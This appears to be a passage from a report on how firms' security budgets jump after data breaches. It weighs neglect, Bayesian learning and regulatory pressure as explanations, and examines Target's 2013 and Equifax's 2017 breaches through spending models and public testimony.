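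Most of this gain doesn't come from reacting to attacks, though. Callegaro and colleagues also tested a plan in which spending changes over the year on a schedule fixed in advance. When the schedule was based on the correct average of about 61 attacks a year, the responsive plan was at most 0.6% better than the fixed one for a firm starting with no extra protection. When the schedule was based on 27 attacks a year, the responsive plan was 8% to 11% better. In this model, reacting helps mainly when the firm has misjudged how often attacks occur.

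Herath and Herath (2008), in *Investments in Information Security*, combine the real-options approach with Bayesian learning, in which the firm revises its estimates as evidence comes in. A simpler calculation can show roughly how much one breach should change a budget. The following example uses Gordon and Loeb's spending formula, but everything else in it, including the numbers, was invented for this report.

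A firm might think it has a 90% chance of being low-risk and a 10% chance of being high-risk. If it spends nothing more on security, its chance of a major breach in any year is 1% if it is low-risk and 10% if it is high-risk. Its average estimate of the yearly risk is therefore 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

Then it suffers a breach. Breaches are ten times as common at high-risk companies, so the firm should now think it much more likely that it is one of them. By Bayes' rule, the probability is

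(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.010 / 0.019 ≈ 53%.

The average estimate of the yearly risk rises to about 5.7%, three times the old figure. The firm's existing security spending doesn't affect this calculation, because that spending reduces both risks by the same proportion in the formula below.

Suppose that spending z reduces the chance of a breach from v to v/(αz + 1), as in the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, but with α at one per $1 million, so that the first $1 million halves the risk. *Investing in Cybersecurity* uses the same function, on the same scale, for some of the databases in its worked example. To keep things simple, let v be the yearly chance of a breach without further spending and L the full loss, here $1 billion. Gordon and Loeb's solution for the best level of spending is then

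z = (√(vαL) − 1) / α,

or zero if vαL is less than one. Before the breach, vαL is 19 and the firm should spend about $3.4 million. Afterwards it is about 57, and the firm should spend $6.6 million.

The estimated risk has tripled, but the best level of spending has only about doubled, because each further dollar buys less protection. Even if the breach had proved that the firm was high-risk, the best level would be $9 million. These amounts are on top of the firm's existing basic security. If spending on that stays at $20 million a year, the total budget rises by only about 14%.

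Different assumptions give very different jumps.

| Assumption | Best spending before | Best spending after |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $3.4m | $6.6m |
| The loss is $50 million, not $1 billion | $0 | $0.7m |
| The breach shows that the loss is $4 billion, not $1 billion | $3.4m | $14.1m |
| The firm was 99% sure of a 0.1% risk and gave 1% to a 20% risk | $0.7m | $10.6m |
| The firm had already learned as much from a breach at a similar company | $6.6m | $8.6m |
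| The breach also shows where to spend, which doubles α | $3.4m | $4.9m |

With a loss of $50 million, spending rises from zero, so the increase is infinite in percentage terms but small in dollars. A firm has more reason to increase spending sharply if it learns that breaches cost far more than it thought. Such discoveries may be quite common, because the finance chiefs in the Maryland survey had little confidence in estimates of breach costs.

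The largest rise in the table, about fifteenfold, comes from a firm that was almost certain it was safe. Its reaction to the breach is reasonable given that belief, but the belief itself needs justification. No company has enough history of its own to establish that it will suffer a major breach only once in a thousand years, so the firm must have relied on something else, such as the record of similar companies. If that record supported its confidence, the firm was unlucky. If the firm never looked at the record, or ignored breaches at its competitors, it could have corrected its estimate at little cost, and the jump is a sign of private underinvestment after all. Anyone who explains a very large jump as learning therefore also has to show that the firm's earlier confidence was reasonable.

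A firm that has already learned from a similar company's breach has less to learn from its own. When it is breached, its spending rises by about 30% instead of doubling, because it made most of the increase earlier. The 30% figure assumes that the firm learns as much from another company's breach as from its own. That assumption is generous, but spending would still less than double if the firm learned somewhat less from the other company's breach.

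Learning where to spend, as opposed to how great the danger is, can lower the best level of spending. In the last row of the table, the breach reveals the weak point, and each dollar then achieves twice as much as before. The firm needs to spend $4.9 million, compared with $6.6 million without this knowledge. If the breach had revealed only the weak point and left the estimated risk at 1.9%, the best level of spending would have fallen, to about $2.6 million. Discovering a weak point is therefore not by itself a reason for a bigger budget, although a firm with a small expected loss may find that extra protection is worth buying only once it knows where to put it.

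The size of the jump also depends on β in Gordon and Loeb's formula, which is 1 in all of these examples but can be higher. If β is 2, each dollar reduces the risk more at first, and the original jump is smaller, from about $2.4 million to $3.9 million. Like the original model, the example assumes that the loss doesn't threaten the firm's survival.

### Who pays for the waiting

The main objection to all these arguments is that they leave out the losses of customers and other outsiders. Böhme and Moore acknowledge that their model finds the best response only to the firm's own costs, and that governments may still need to act because of the costs to everyone else. Barth and colleagues measure the attacker's profit, which can be small even when the victims lose a great deal.

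In the consulting example, even modest customer losses make hiring the consultants at once the better choice for the firm and its customers together. Suppose that for every dollar a breach costs the firm, its customers lose another 50 cents. Hiring at once is then worth $1.16 million to the two combined, and waiting a month is worth $1.15 million. If the customers lose as much as the firm does, hiring at once is better by $180,000. The firm would still wait, and its customers would put up with a month of avoidable breaches while it found out whether the consultants were worth their fee.

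## The view that the jump measures outside pressure, and where the three views part

Customers have no say in a company's security budget before a breach, but afterwards they can sue, regulators can investigate, and reporters can ask the chief executive what has changed. On the third view, the company increases its spending to satisfy these people, by whatever amount that takes. The jump would then be weak evidence about whether the old budget was too small or the new one is right.

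### How pressure turns into money

Sometimes a legal settlement sets the amount. After a breach, the health insurer Anthem settled with a class of about 79 million people and agreed to almost triple its yearly spending on data security for three years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Anthem, Inc. Data Breach Litigation* (2018). After five breaches between 2012 and 2016, Yahoo agreed to spend at least $66 million a year on security and employ 200 full-time security staff, according to the law firm Proskauer's commentary *Is Your Class Action Settlement Reasonable?* (2020). Equifax also agreed to a minimum level of security spending.

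These figures may have little to do with risk. If a settlement requires a company to triple its security budget, one that had spent $5 million a year must add $10 million, while one that had spent $50 million must add $100 million. The companies that had spent the most before therefore have to add the most. Courts also judge settlements partly by earlier ones. The judge in the Yahoo case compared its $117.5 million compensation fund, or $0.60 a person, with Anthem's $115 million fund, or $1.46 a person. That comparison concerned compensation, not the security budget, but lawyers negotiating the next settlement have an obvious reason to start from the last one.

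T-Mobile's settlement shows how hard it is to tell how much a promised sum adds to a firm's security spending. After a breach in 2021, its fifth in four years, T-Mobile agreed to spend $150 million above its budgeted baseline over two years, according to Hunton's *T-Mobile to Pay $500 Million to Settle Claims Related to 2021 Breach* (2022). But T-Mobile's earlier financial guidance had allowed for the $150 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *T-Mobile US in $500m Pact to Settle Suit Over Cyberattack* (2022). The settlement may therefore have committed T-Mobile to spending it had already planned, though it may have planned that spending because it expected to settle.

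T-Mobile told investors in a filing that the money was for "data security and related technology". "Related technology" could cover a lot of ordinary IT modernisation, like the relabelled server replacement mentioned earlier.

Pressure also gets old requests approved. Suppose a security chief has asked for ten projects costing $1 million each, and the finance chief has refused them all. Three would have saved the company more than they cost. After a breach, the board wants to announce something quickly, and the security chief has a list ready, so the board funds all ten. The budget jumps by $10 million, but only $3 million reflects earlier underspending. The extra money that executives in the Maryland interviews described could have come about this way, but it also fits the other two views. The old requests are better evidence than the jump, because they show which measures the company had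 considered, when, and at what price.

### The alarm and the sticker

Some of the new money may go on measures that mainly look good. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes substantive adoption, in which an organisation builds a practice into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which it mainly wants outsiders to see that it has the practice. Symbolic adoption needn't be dishonest. An organisation can buy a good security product to satisfy a regulator and then never train anyone to use it. After a breach, symbolic measures, unlike substantive ones, mainly address the legal and public-relations effects rather than the cause.

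Angst and colleagues studied more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. They couldn't directly observe which hospitals were symbolic adopters, so they used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over time. They then checked whether the groups differed in the ways theory predicted. Smaller, older and for-profit hospitals were more likely to fall into the group Angst and colleagues call symbolic. In that group, higher security investment was associated with a likelihood of breach that rose over the years, while in the other group the likelihood levelled off after the first year.

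The study can't show that symbolic spending causes breaches. The model used breach records to form the groups, so one group's worse record is partly a result of the method, and calling that group's spending "symbolic" is an interpretation. Hospitals with more to steal may also buy more security. Still, across all the hospitals, those that invested more had more breaches, which is a good reason not to judge a company's safety by its security budget.

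### Flood insurance after a flood

American flood insurance is a useful comparison because researchers can follow millions of decisions to buy protection before and after a disaster. Homeowners choose each year whether to have a policy. The federal government sets the price, which hardly changes after a flood, and local flood maps and decades of flood records are public.

Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that the number of flood insurance policies per person peaks the year after a flood, at 9% above its level the year before the flood. It then falls, and after nine years Gallagher can no longer distinguish the effect from zero. When another flood hits the same community, the rise and fall repeat.

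A homeowner who used the whole record would react less. In the standard learning model that Gallagher tests, someone who has seen S floods in t years puts the yearly chance of a flood at

(S + α) / (t + α + β),

where α and β describe what the person believed before seeing any records. Leave those two out for simplicity, and suppose there have been five floods in 50 years. The estimate is 10%, and another flood the next year raises it to 6/51, or about 12%. Now take a homeowner who gives each year 10% less weight than the year after it. This person in effect has only about ten years of experience. Starting from the same 10%, the flood raises the estimate to 19%, and about six dry years bring it back down. Gallagher found that the full-record model can't match both the size of the real jump and the speed of the decline, while models that discount old floods can.

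Homeowners may forget old floods, or newcomers may never hear about them. People may also judge the danger by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call availability bias. Gallagher's evidence on newcomers is mixed. People seem to drop insurance while they still live in the house. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events* reports that only 49% of the policies first bought in 2001 were still in force two years later, and 20% after eight years, while the average stay in a home was seven years.

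Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that escaped the flood but shared a television market with flooded ones. The rise was just as large when the flooded places had a different flood history from the viewers' own communities, so viewers don't seem to have considered how relevant the news was to them. A board that raises its security budget after any widely reported breach, whether or not the victim resembles its own company, would be making the same mistake.

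Part of the jump reflects outside pressure rather than a change of mind. Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, studied hurricanes on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts and found that the share of households with flood insurance rose by a little over 7% after a hurricane, but the effect was gone within three years. People in high-risk areas who accept federal disaster aid must buy flood insurance. Resources' *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane* reports that when Kousky counted only voluntary purchases, the rise was just 1.5%. Most of the increase therefore came from the aid requirement, and the total alone would overstate how much homeowners had learned from the hurricane.

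Companies could forget in much the same way, as the executives who went through the breach leave and their successors look for savings. A company that had learned from the breach would cut back much more slowly. In the earlier example of a firm unsure whether it was low-risk or high-risk, one breach raised its estimate of the yearly risk from 1.9% to 5.7%. Nine years without another breach would lower the estimate only to about 3.9%. The best level of extra spending would fall from $6.6 million to $5.2 million, still well above the original $3.4 million. If an actual company's budget returned to its old level as soon as a three-year settlement ran out, learning would be a poor explanation for the jump.

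The comparison with insurance is limited because a policy lasts a year, while a rebuilt network keeps working after the company has paid for it. Spending can therefore fall because the company has finished rebuilding, so recurring costs such as staff and monitoring are better evidence.

### Pressure that corrects a mistake

Money spent under pressure can still be worthwhile. A lawsuit, like the threatened fine in the earlier credit bureau example, can make a company protect customers whose losses it had ignored. Gallagher makes a similar point about flood insurance. Many homeowners probably have too little, so even a temporary rise in coverage could leave them better off, though some may buy too much after a flood that has little bearing on their own risk.

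Some evidence suggests that pressure improves security. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, studied US state laws, passed at different times, that required firms to tell customers about breaches. Once such a law applied to them, firms had significantly fewer breaches and were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and repair weak IT controls. Aniket Kesari, in an article whose abstract Public Citizen reprinted, found that basic disclosure duties did little, while a duty to notify state regulators cut reports of identity theft by about 10%. However, Greenwood and Vaaler found no fall in breaches after the laws, according to Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*. Because the studies disagree, it is hard to put much weight on any one of these results.

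These laws also apply to firms that have never had a breach, so they don't show whether a breached firm spends its extra money well. Bana and colleagues' own finding is more relevant. When a breach draws a lot of news coverage and web searches, firms shift their hiring towards security staff and away from lawyers and publicists. Customers probably add less pressure, since only 11% of respondents in a survey cited by Bana and colleagues had stopped dealing with a firm after a breach.

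Outside pressure can plausibly move a budget in the right direction. It is less likely to lead to the right amount, because a minimum based on the old budget or on another company's settlement would match the best level of spending only by luck.

### Telling the three views apart

A single company might have left a known flaw open, discovered that breaches cost more than it had thought, and then accepted a minimum level of security spending in court. We probably can't work out exactly how much of its jump in spending came from each cause, but we can still ask which view fits the evidence best.

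It is most useful to know both whether the company knew about the weakness and whether it spent the new money on fixing it. Leaving open a known flaw that was cheap to fix is a sign of neglect, but if the company then spent most of the new money on other things, outside pressure more likely explains the size of the jump. Comparing the company with its peers is of limited help, because a whole industry can neglect the same danger.

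In the table, "neglect" means private underinvestment. Social underinvestment is compatible with all three columns, because a company can ignore its customers' losses whether it raises its budget because it regrets its past spending, has learned something new or fears a court ruling.

| Question | If the jump shows neglect | If it shows rational learning | If it shows outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
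| Did the firm already know of the weakness? | Yes, or it could have found out cheaply | No, or it had good reason to think an attack unlikely | Could be either |
| Did the new money go to it? | Yes, largely to measures the firm could have bought before | Yes, or to other risks that the attack revealed | Only partly; much went to visible measures or general IT |
| Were breached firms below their peers beforehand? | Usually, unless the whole industry was neglectful | Not by much | Not necessarily |
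| Is the jump larger than learning can justify? | Often, because the firm is also catching up | No | Often, because the size follows settlements and headlines |
| Who bore the loss? | The firm bore enough that prevention would have paid | The firm bore a loss it could survive | Mostly outsiders, until courts or regulators made the firm pay |
| Does the spending last? | Yes, at least the recurring part | Yes, with a slow decline if no more attacks come | It falls when the settlement ends or attention fades |

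## Target: whether the new money went to the weakness that was exploited

Outsiders can compare the route the thieves took into Target's systems with what the company bought afterwards. John Mulligan, then Target's finance chief, testified to Congress three times in early 2014. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reconstructed the attack in a "kill chain" analysis, which divides an attack into steps and treats each as a chance to stop it. Parts of the reconstruction are uncertain because the staff relied on press reports and outside experts, and Target's own investigators had not yet finished.

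### What Target already had

When Senator Al Franken brought up reports that Target's security was "astonishingly" weak, Mulligan replied that the company had spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" on protecting customers, according to the Star Tribune. The next day he told a House subcommittee that Target had spent the money over several years on security software, audits, and a team of more than 300 people. He added that an outside firm had compared Target with Fortune 100 retailers in 2013 and found its technology as good as theirs or better.

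The sum is too vague for outsiders to work out how far Target's security budget rose after the breach. It could mean $200 million over five years, which is $40 million a year, or $900 million over three years, which is $300 million a year.

Target also held a certificate for the payment card industry's security standard, which card companies require retailers to meet. The security firm Trustwave certified Target on 20 September 2013, as Mulligan (2014) noted in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy*, and the thieves got in 53 days later. Managers could take some comfort from the certificate, but its limits were known, since the trade publication Digital Transactions places Target on a growing list of companies that passed the inspection and reported a breach within a year.

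Target had no CISO. Its security teams reported to several different executives, Mulligan told senators in March 2014 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Hearing 113-531*).

### From a supplier's password to the tills

The refrigeration contractor, Fazio Mechanical Services, had remote access to Target's network for billing, contracts and project management. At least two months before the breach, thieves sent Fazio infected emails and stole its login details. According to the Senate Commerce Committee staff, Fazio reportedly used a free security program that didn't check for threats in real time. A former Target manager said the company rarely asked small contractors for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

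Mulligan told the Senate Commerce Committee that Target regularly evaluated the suppliers it considered high-risk, checked medium-risk ones less often, and didn't evaluate low-risk ones. He didn't say which group Fazio was in, but he agreed that poor security at a supplier had contributed to the breach.

The thieves had a refrigeration contractor's password, which should not have allowed them to reach the tills. One theory is that they used a default account in a product for managing computers, although the card industry's standard requires companies to remove or change such accounts. Mulligan cited the passed inspection as evidence that Target had properly separated the parts of its network, but he couldn't explain how the thieves had crossed from one part to another.

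By 30 November, the thieves had installed their card-copying software on most of the tills. A version of it sold on the black market for about $2,000. A director at the security firm McAfee called the software "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", but a Homeland Security official called it "incredibly sophisticated".

The kind of malware used on Target's tills was not new. The FBI had seen it since 2011, and Visa reportedly issued two warnings about its use against retailers, in April and August 2013, with advice on reducing the risk. The committee's staff cited press reports that Target's security staff had also raised concerns about weaknesses in the tills, but couldn't tell whether the company had acted on those concerns. So it is hard to argue that Target could learn of the danger only from its own breach. But the public record doesn't show whether Target's security staff had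 pointed to a particular flaw that was cheap to fix.

### The alerts

The thieves also needed to get the card numbers out. On 30 November they installed software for this on a Target server, and they updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. Target's detection system, from the security company FireEye, raised an urgent alert each time. Target's Symantec antivirus software had already detected suspicious activity on the same server around 28 November. The security team didn't act on the alerts and had not allowed the FireEye system to delete malicious software automatically.

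Card data began leaving the network on 2 December, so Target had about two days after the first FireEye alert to prevent the theft. The thieves then spent two weeks sending out data, mostly during business hours, when the traffic was less likely to stand out. Target learned of the problem on 12 December, when the Justice Department called.

Many companies hear about their breaches from someone else. Trustwave's Phillip Smith told the U.S. House of Representatives that only 24% of the breached businesses in the firm's 2013 report had detected the intrusion themselves, and that detection took 210 days on average. But Target had bought products that did detect the intruders, whereas antivirus products at Neiman Marcus, a retailer that suffered a similar attack, had failed to recognise the malicious software.

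Target's systems logged more than a billion events a day and passed a few hundred of them to its security staff, who opened dozens of cases, according to Mulligan (2014) in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*. The staff had evaluated some of the intruders' activity and made a judgment about it, which the company was then reviewing. The FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff thought the security team might have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised many like it.

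Investigating every alert thoroughly might not have been worth the cost to Target. At a hypothetical 300 alerts a day and an extra $100 in staff time for each, it would have cost about $11 million a year. The breach cost Target about $200 million after insurance, so the investigations would have paid for themselves only if they cut the yearly chance of such a breach by more than five percentage points.

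The case for neglect is much stronger for these particular alerts. Two separate products had flagged the same server within a few days, and one had marked its alerts as urgent. Checking that server would probably have taken a few hours. Target seems to have paid less attention to the alerts than was in its own interest, but this isn't good evidence that its security budget was too small, because it had already paid for the software and the staff. The team may have had too few people for the number of alerts, but Mulligan didn't blame a shortage. He said the company was asking whether it had "the right personnel in the right positions".

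### What Target changed

Target's response covered most of the thieves' route.

| Step in the attack | Target's earlier defence | Change after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Log in as a supplier | Often only a password for small contractors | Two-factor login for more users, and access for fewer people |
| Move from the supplier's system to the tills | Network separation that had passed inspection | Stronger firewalls between parts of the network |
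| Install software on the tills | Antivirus software | Whitelisting, which lets only approved programs run |
| Send the card data out | Detection software and a team to review alerts | A review of staffing and decisions, and later a CISO and a new monitoring centre |
| Make counterfeit cards | None on cards with only a magnetic stripe | Chip cards and readers, for $100 million |

In his testimony, *Privacy in the Digital Age*, Mulligan (2014) gave prices for only two security measures, the $100 million for chip technology and $5 million for a campaign to educate the public about cybersecurity and scams. He gave no figures for the firewalls, the two-factor login or the whitelisting, which dealt most directly with the break-in. The $100 million is therefore a poor measure of what Target spent on the weakness that the thieves had exploited.

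Most of the $100 million also wasn't new. Target (2014) announced that it was "accelerating" its move to chip cards, and Mulligan told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company would finish more than six months earlier than previously planned. By early February, about 300 of Target's nearly 1,800 US stores already had the new readers. If Target would otherwise have spent the same $100 million six months later, spending it early cost about $4 million at 8% annual interest, plus any extra for faster installation. The 2014 budget could still have jumped, with a matching fall the year after.

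Target had a strong reason to buy the chip readers even without a breach, because it was already under outside pressure from the card industry. In 2011, two years before the breach, Visa announced a plan to move American shops to chip cards. From October 2015, a shop without a chip reader would have to pay for fraud committed there with a chip card.

Mulligan said that Target also accelerated its whitelisting project. The change of schedule could mean that the company had been too slow to protect its tills, or that the original schedule was reasonable and the breach made the project more urgent.

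### What chips would have prevented

According to Krebs on Security (2014), chip readers alone would not have saved any cards from theft. Thieves can still copy card numbers and expiry dates and use them for online purchases unless the shop also encrypts card data all the way from the reader to the payment processor.

A card's chip produces a code that works for only one transaction, so thieves can't use the stolen data to make a working counterfeit card. Ellen Richey of Visa told the Senate Commerce Committee that counterfeit cards accounted for about 70% of the fraud in physical shops. A PIN helps prevent the use of lost or stolen cards. Thieves can still use a stolen chip card number in online shops, which don't need the chip, so Mulligan overstated the protection when he wrote that the number was "useless without the chip".

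The breach did not affect Target's Canadian stores, which accepted chip cards. Those stores also used different till software, so the chips may not have been the reason. In the United States, chip readers would have made little difference in 2013, even against counterfeiting, because the vast majority of American cards had no chip and customers would have kept swiping the magnetic stripe.

Target had already discovered this problem. More than ten years before the breach, it installed chip readers and put chips in its own Visa cards. It gave up after about three years because few others had done the same, and customers gained little from a card that worked differently in only one chain. Target also had limited losses of its own to prevent. Other banks had issued most of the stolen cards, and by March 2014 Target had seen only about $2 million in extra fraud on its Visa cards. The lack of chips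 in 2013 is therefore better evidence of social underinvestment across the payment system than of a mistake by Target's managers.

### Breach costs and security spending

The much larger sums reported for Target's breach are mostly the cost of the damage. Mulligan told the Senate Commerce Committee that the first $61 million went on things like the response and credit monitoring for customers. The reported total later reached $248 million, according to the research site beSpacific. Target eventually put it at $292 million, of which insurance covered $90 million and the company paid $202 million.

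The $292 million in data breach expenses didn't make the tills any harder to break into. Target (2017) treats these expenses as unusual items and leaves them out of adjusted earnings. Adding them to the $100 million for chips would give almost $400 million, but that total would be a poor measure of how much Target had raised its security budget.

### New people and a late settlement

Target, which was eligible because of its financial operations, joined the financial sector's information-sharing group in March 2014. According to Mulligan, it was the first retailer to do so. A month earlier, a congressman had asked him why Target wasn't a member, and he didn't know. Target therefore wasn't behind other retailers, but the whole industry may have been missing a cheap source of information.

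Target's chief information officer left that spring, and so did its chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel. The breach may not have been the only reason Steinhafel left, because Target was also losing a lot of money on its expansion into Canada. In June 2014 the company hired its first CISO, Brad Maiorino, from General Motors. It later opened a Cyber Fusion Center, where analysts watch for attacks around the clock. These changes came closest to addressing the failure over the alerts, because they gave one executive responsibility for security and strengthened the team that had to decide which warnings mattered.

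In May 2017 Target agreed to pay $18.5 million to 47 states and the District of Columbia. The settlement also required it to keep card data separate from the rest of its network, use two-factor login for certain accounts, put an executive in charge of security and hire an outside assessor. Target had already announced or made several of these changes in 2014, so the settlement came too late to explain the timing of the new spending. Managers may still have expected regulators to demand the changes. The settlement also made them harder to abandon once public attention had moved on.

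## Equifax: what the billion-dollar programme paid for

Target's staff had to pick a few alerts out of hundreds. Equifax had an easier task, because two months before the theft began, the US government had warned it about the specific flaw the thieves would use. The evidence of neglect is therefore stronger than at Target, but it's much less clear that Equifax needed a bigger security budget to prevent the breach.

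### The warning and the missed repair

The flaw was in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. Equifax used it for its dispute portal, where people upload documents to challenge errors in their credit records. The Department of Homeland Security warned of the flaw on 8 March 2017, and Equifax sent the warning to its system administrators the next day. But the mailing list was out of date, and the warning didn't reach the people responsible for installing the fix, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. A network scan a week later missed the portal.

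On 10 March, before Equifax had repaired the flaw, unidentified intruders found it in the portal and confirmed that they could run commands there, but they took no data. The theft began on 13 May, and Equifax officials told GAO that this was a separate incident. Equifax's policy gave staff 48 hours to make such repairs, according to the prepared testimony of Richard Smith, its chief executive at the time. Meeting that deadline might not have kept out the first intruders, but it would have closed this route about nine weeks before the theft began.

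The portal used three databases. Once inside, the thieves found unencrypted usernames and passwords that let them into 48 more, all unrelated to disputed credit records. They ran about 9,000 queries, far more than normal business required, and Equifax had not limited how often anyone could query the databases.

Equifax had bought a device to inspect network traffic for signs of an attack. The device let encrypted traffic through unchecked because a digital certificate had expired, and the thieves used encrypted connections. Official accounts differ on how long the certificate had been expired. GAO says it expired about ten months before the breach, the Senate's investigations subcommittee says eight months before Equifax discovered the breach, and the House Oversight Committee says it went 19 months without renewal. When an administrator replaced the certificate on 29 July, the inspections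 resumed and signs of the intruders appeared. Equifax shut down the portal the next day.

This certificate was one of more than 300 that Equifax had let expire, including 79 for monitoring important parts of the business, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018).

Equifax also had a written warning that known flaws were going unfixed. A 2015 internal audit found more than 8,500 of them still open, according to the Senate subcommittee's March 2019 report. The company never carried out a formal follow-up audit. It also lacked a complete inventory of its computer systems, so staff couldn't be sure where a given program was running. The subcommittee blamed "a broader culture of complacency", according to The Hill's *Senate panel accuses Equifax of neglecting cybersecurity ahead of 2017 breach*. Mark Begor,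 who became chief executive in 2018, objected that a breach doesn't show that a company had no security programme or failed to take security seriously.

Begor is right about that, and a backlog of 8,500 flaws doesn't prove neglect either. But the auditors had found fault with the same process that failed two years later. Equifax's two main competitors, TransUnion and Experian, found their vulnerable copies of Struts quickly. According to the subcommittee, they kept inventories of their systems and scanned them more often. So Equifax seems to have been worse than its peers at a basic task, and it knew this was a weak point.

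### The old budget

Smith told the Senate Banking Committee that Equifax had spent an estimated sum "approaching a quarter billion dollars" on security over three years, or about $83 million a year. This was about 12% of its IT spending, within the 10% to 14% range that he took from an IBM benchmark for financial companies (*An Examination of the Equifax Cybersecurity Breach*, 2018). A day earlier he had told the U.S. House that about 225 people worked on security.

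These are a departing executive's estimates, and he didn't say what they included. They also don't show that the budget was large enough. Equifax held sensitive records on most American adults, so spending an average share of its IT budget on security could easily have been too little.

Senator Sherrod Brown asked Smith whether Equifax should have spent more on protecting data and less on his pay, which Brown put at about $69 million since 2016. Smith said that Equifax had faced no "financial constraint" and that the question, with hindsight, was whether it could have spent the money differently. He had some reason to say this, because a chief executive who admits refusing money for security invites lawsuits. But his answer also reflected badly on Equifax, since it meant the company had enough money and still didn't install a free patch. Most of the causes that GAO lists also fit his account.

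### A total that kept growing

After the breach, Equifax began replacing much of its technology. Begor (2019), in *Written Testimony of Mark Begor*, told Congress that the company was raising its technology spending by $1.25 billion over 2018 to 2020, to about $1 billion a year. By 2021 Equifax was describing a $1.5 billion programme. Equifax's *2025 Security Annual Report* puts the "security and technology transformation" at $3 billion and calls it "principally complete".

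These totals cover different periods, and all of them combine security with other technology. Much of the work was moving Equifax's systems to the cloud, meaning computers rented from companies such as Google. In the 2025 report, Begor says the finished programme helped Equifax develop products faster, and the company launched more than 180 that year. Equifax might have paid for much of this work even without a breach.

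The money can't be divided neatly into security and growth. Suppose a new system costs $100 million and is worth $80 million in extra sales and $40 million in avoided breaches. Neither benefit alone would justify the cost, but together they do. A finance chief could defend labelling anywhere from $20 million to $40 million of the cost as security. The House Oversight Committee found that Equifax's old, complex, custom-built systems had made security especially hard, so replacing them probably did make the company safer. But the whole $3 billion can't be counted as earlier underspending on security, just as the whole $100 million couldn't be in the example.

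Begor also listed work that was plainly about security. In 2018 Equifax opened a round-the-clock monitoring centre, deleted data it no longer needed, tightened control over thousands of powerful accounts and tested the defences of hundreds of applications that outsiders could reach. He gave no prices for this work, but he did for two items that would do little to keep a thief out of the databases: more than $80 million for services to help consumers after the breach, and over $50 million for better consumer websites and call centres.

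The staff figures have the same problem. Begor said Equifax had added nearly 1,000 full-time "IT and security professionals" in 2018, but in 2025 it had just over 400 dedicated security staff. Unless the security team shrank sharply after 2018, most of the 1,000 must have been in general IT. The security team had grown by about 80% in eight years from Smith's figure of 225, and some of that growth would be normal for an expanding company.

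### Pressure from regulators and customers

Before the breach, federal regulators had little power to check how well Equifax protected its data. According to GAO, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced the data security rules for credit bureaus but had no authority to inspect them routinely, so it typically had to wait for an incident before acting. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) could inspect the larger bureaus but had no authority over the main rule on safeguarding customer data. Equifax therefore had much more to fear from regulators after a breach than before one.

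Both agencies opened investigations in September 2017. In June 2018 eight state regulators ordered Equifax to improve, among other things, its board oversight and software patching. CBS News reported that no federal agency had announced any enforcement action by the first anniversary of the breach.

Equifax reached a federal settlement in July 2019. According to EPIC, a privacy campaign group, the company agreed to pay up to $425 million to consumers, a $100 million civil fine and $175 million to the states. The FTC's order also required a full security programme, a yearly certification from the board and an outside assessment every two years. In a separate settlement with consumers, Equifax promised to spend at least $1 billion on "data security and related technology" over five years.

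Equifax had announced larger plans five months before the federal settlement, when Begor told Congress about the extra $1.25 billion. He planned to spend it in three years, not five. Some of that money may not have counted towards the minimum. Even so, as with T-Mobile's $150 million, the promise to spend the minimum probably added little to a budget that Equifax may have set with a settlement in mind, though it did make the spending harder to cut later.

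Equifax also had to satisfy its customers, mainly lenders, employers and government agencies, which can take their business elsewhere, unlike the people in its files. The Internal Revenue Service ended one of its contracts with Equifax. According to GAO, the IRS, the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service also inspected the company's security and told it to fix a number of lesser technical problems. Equifax had lost some of the security certifications that reassure customers. Regaining them protected revenue, whether or not it made a breach less likely, and Begor counted getting most of them back among the main achievements of 2018.

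### New managers, directors and bonuses

Smith left in September 2017, less than three weeks after Equifax announced the breach. By February 2019 the board had four new directors, including Begor, and the company had a new technology chief and new heads of privacy and risk. Its new CISO, Jamil Farshchi, came from Home Depot.

Farshchi reported directly to the chief executive, whereas the previous security chief had reported to the company's top lawyer. The House Oversight Committee found that Equifax had no clear lines of authority in IT, which left a gap between writing security policies and carrying them out. For example, the security department could set the 48-hour deadline, but other people had to install the repair, and nobody made sure that they had.

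Equifax also added a security goal to the annual bonus plan for every eligible employee, and the CISO developed measures to help directors judge the company's security. Begor didn't say how much of the bonus depended on the goal. If it was a small part, shared among thousands of people, it would give an administrator little reason to install a patch sooner. But changes to reporting lines and bonus rules cost almost nothing compared with $1.25 billion, and they were aimed more directly at the missed patch than the move to the cloud was.

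### How much security spending rose

Smith's figures imply an IT budget of about $690 million a year before the breach. Begor's figures imply that Equifax would have spent about $580 million a year on technology without the extra money. The two estimates are probably based on different definitions of technology spending, but they are close enough for a rough comparison.

The table starts from Smith's figure of $83 million a year for security and shows how much spending rose under four assumptions about the new money. The last column shows how much the company's estimate of its expected loss would have to rise to justify the new budget, if the old budget had been right. It uses Gordon and Loeb's formula with β = 1, under which the best budget, when large, grows roughly with the square root of the expected loss.

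| Assumption about 2018–2020 | Security spending per year | Compared with before | Rise in expected loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security stayed at 12% of technology spending | $120m | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Equifax spent the settlement minimum, all on security | $200m | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| Half of the extra money went to security | $290m | 3.5 times | 12 times |
| All of the extra money went to security | $500m | 6 times | 36 times |

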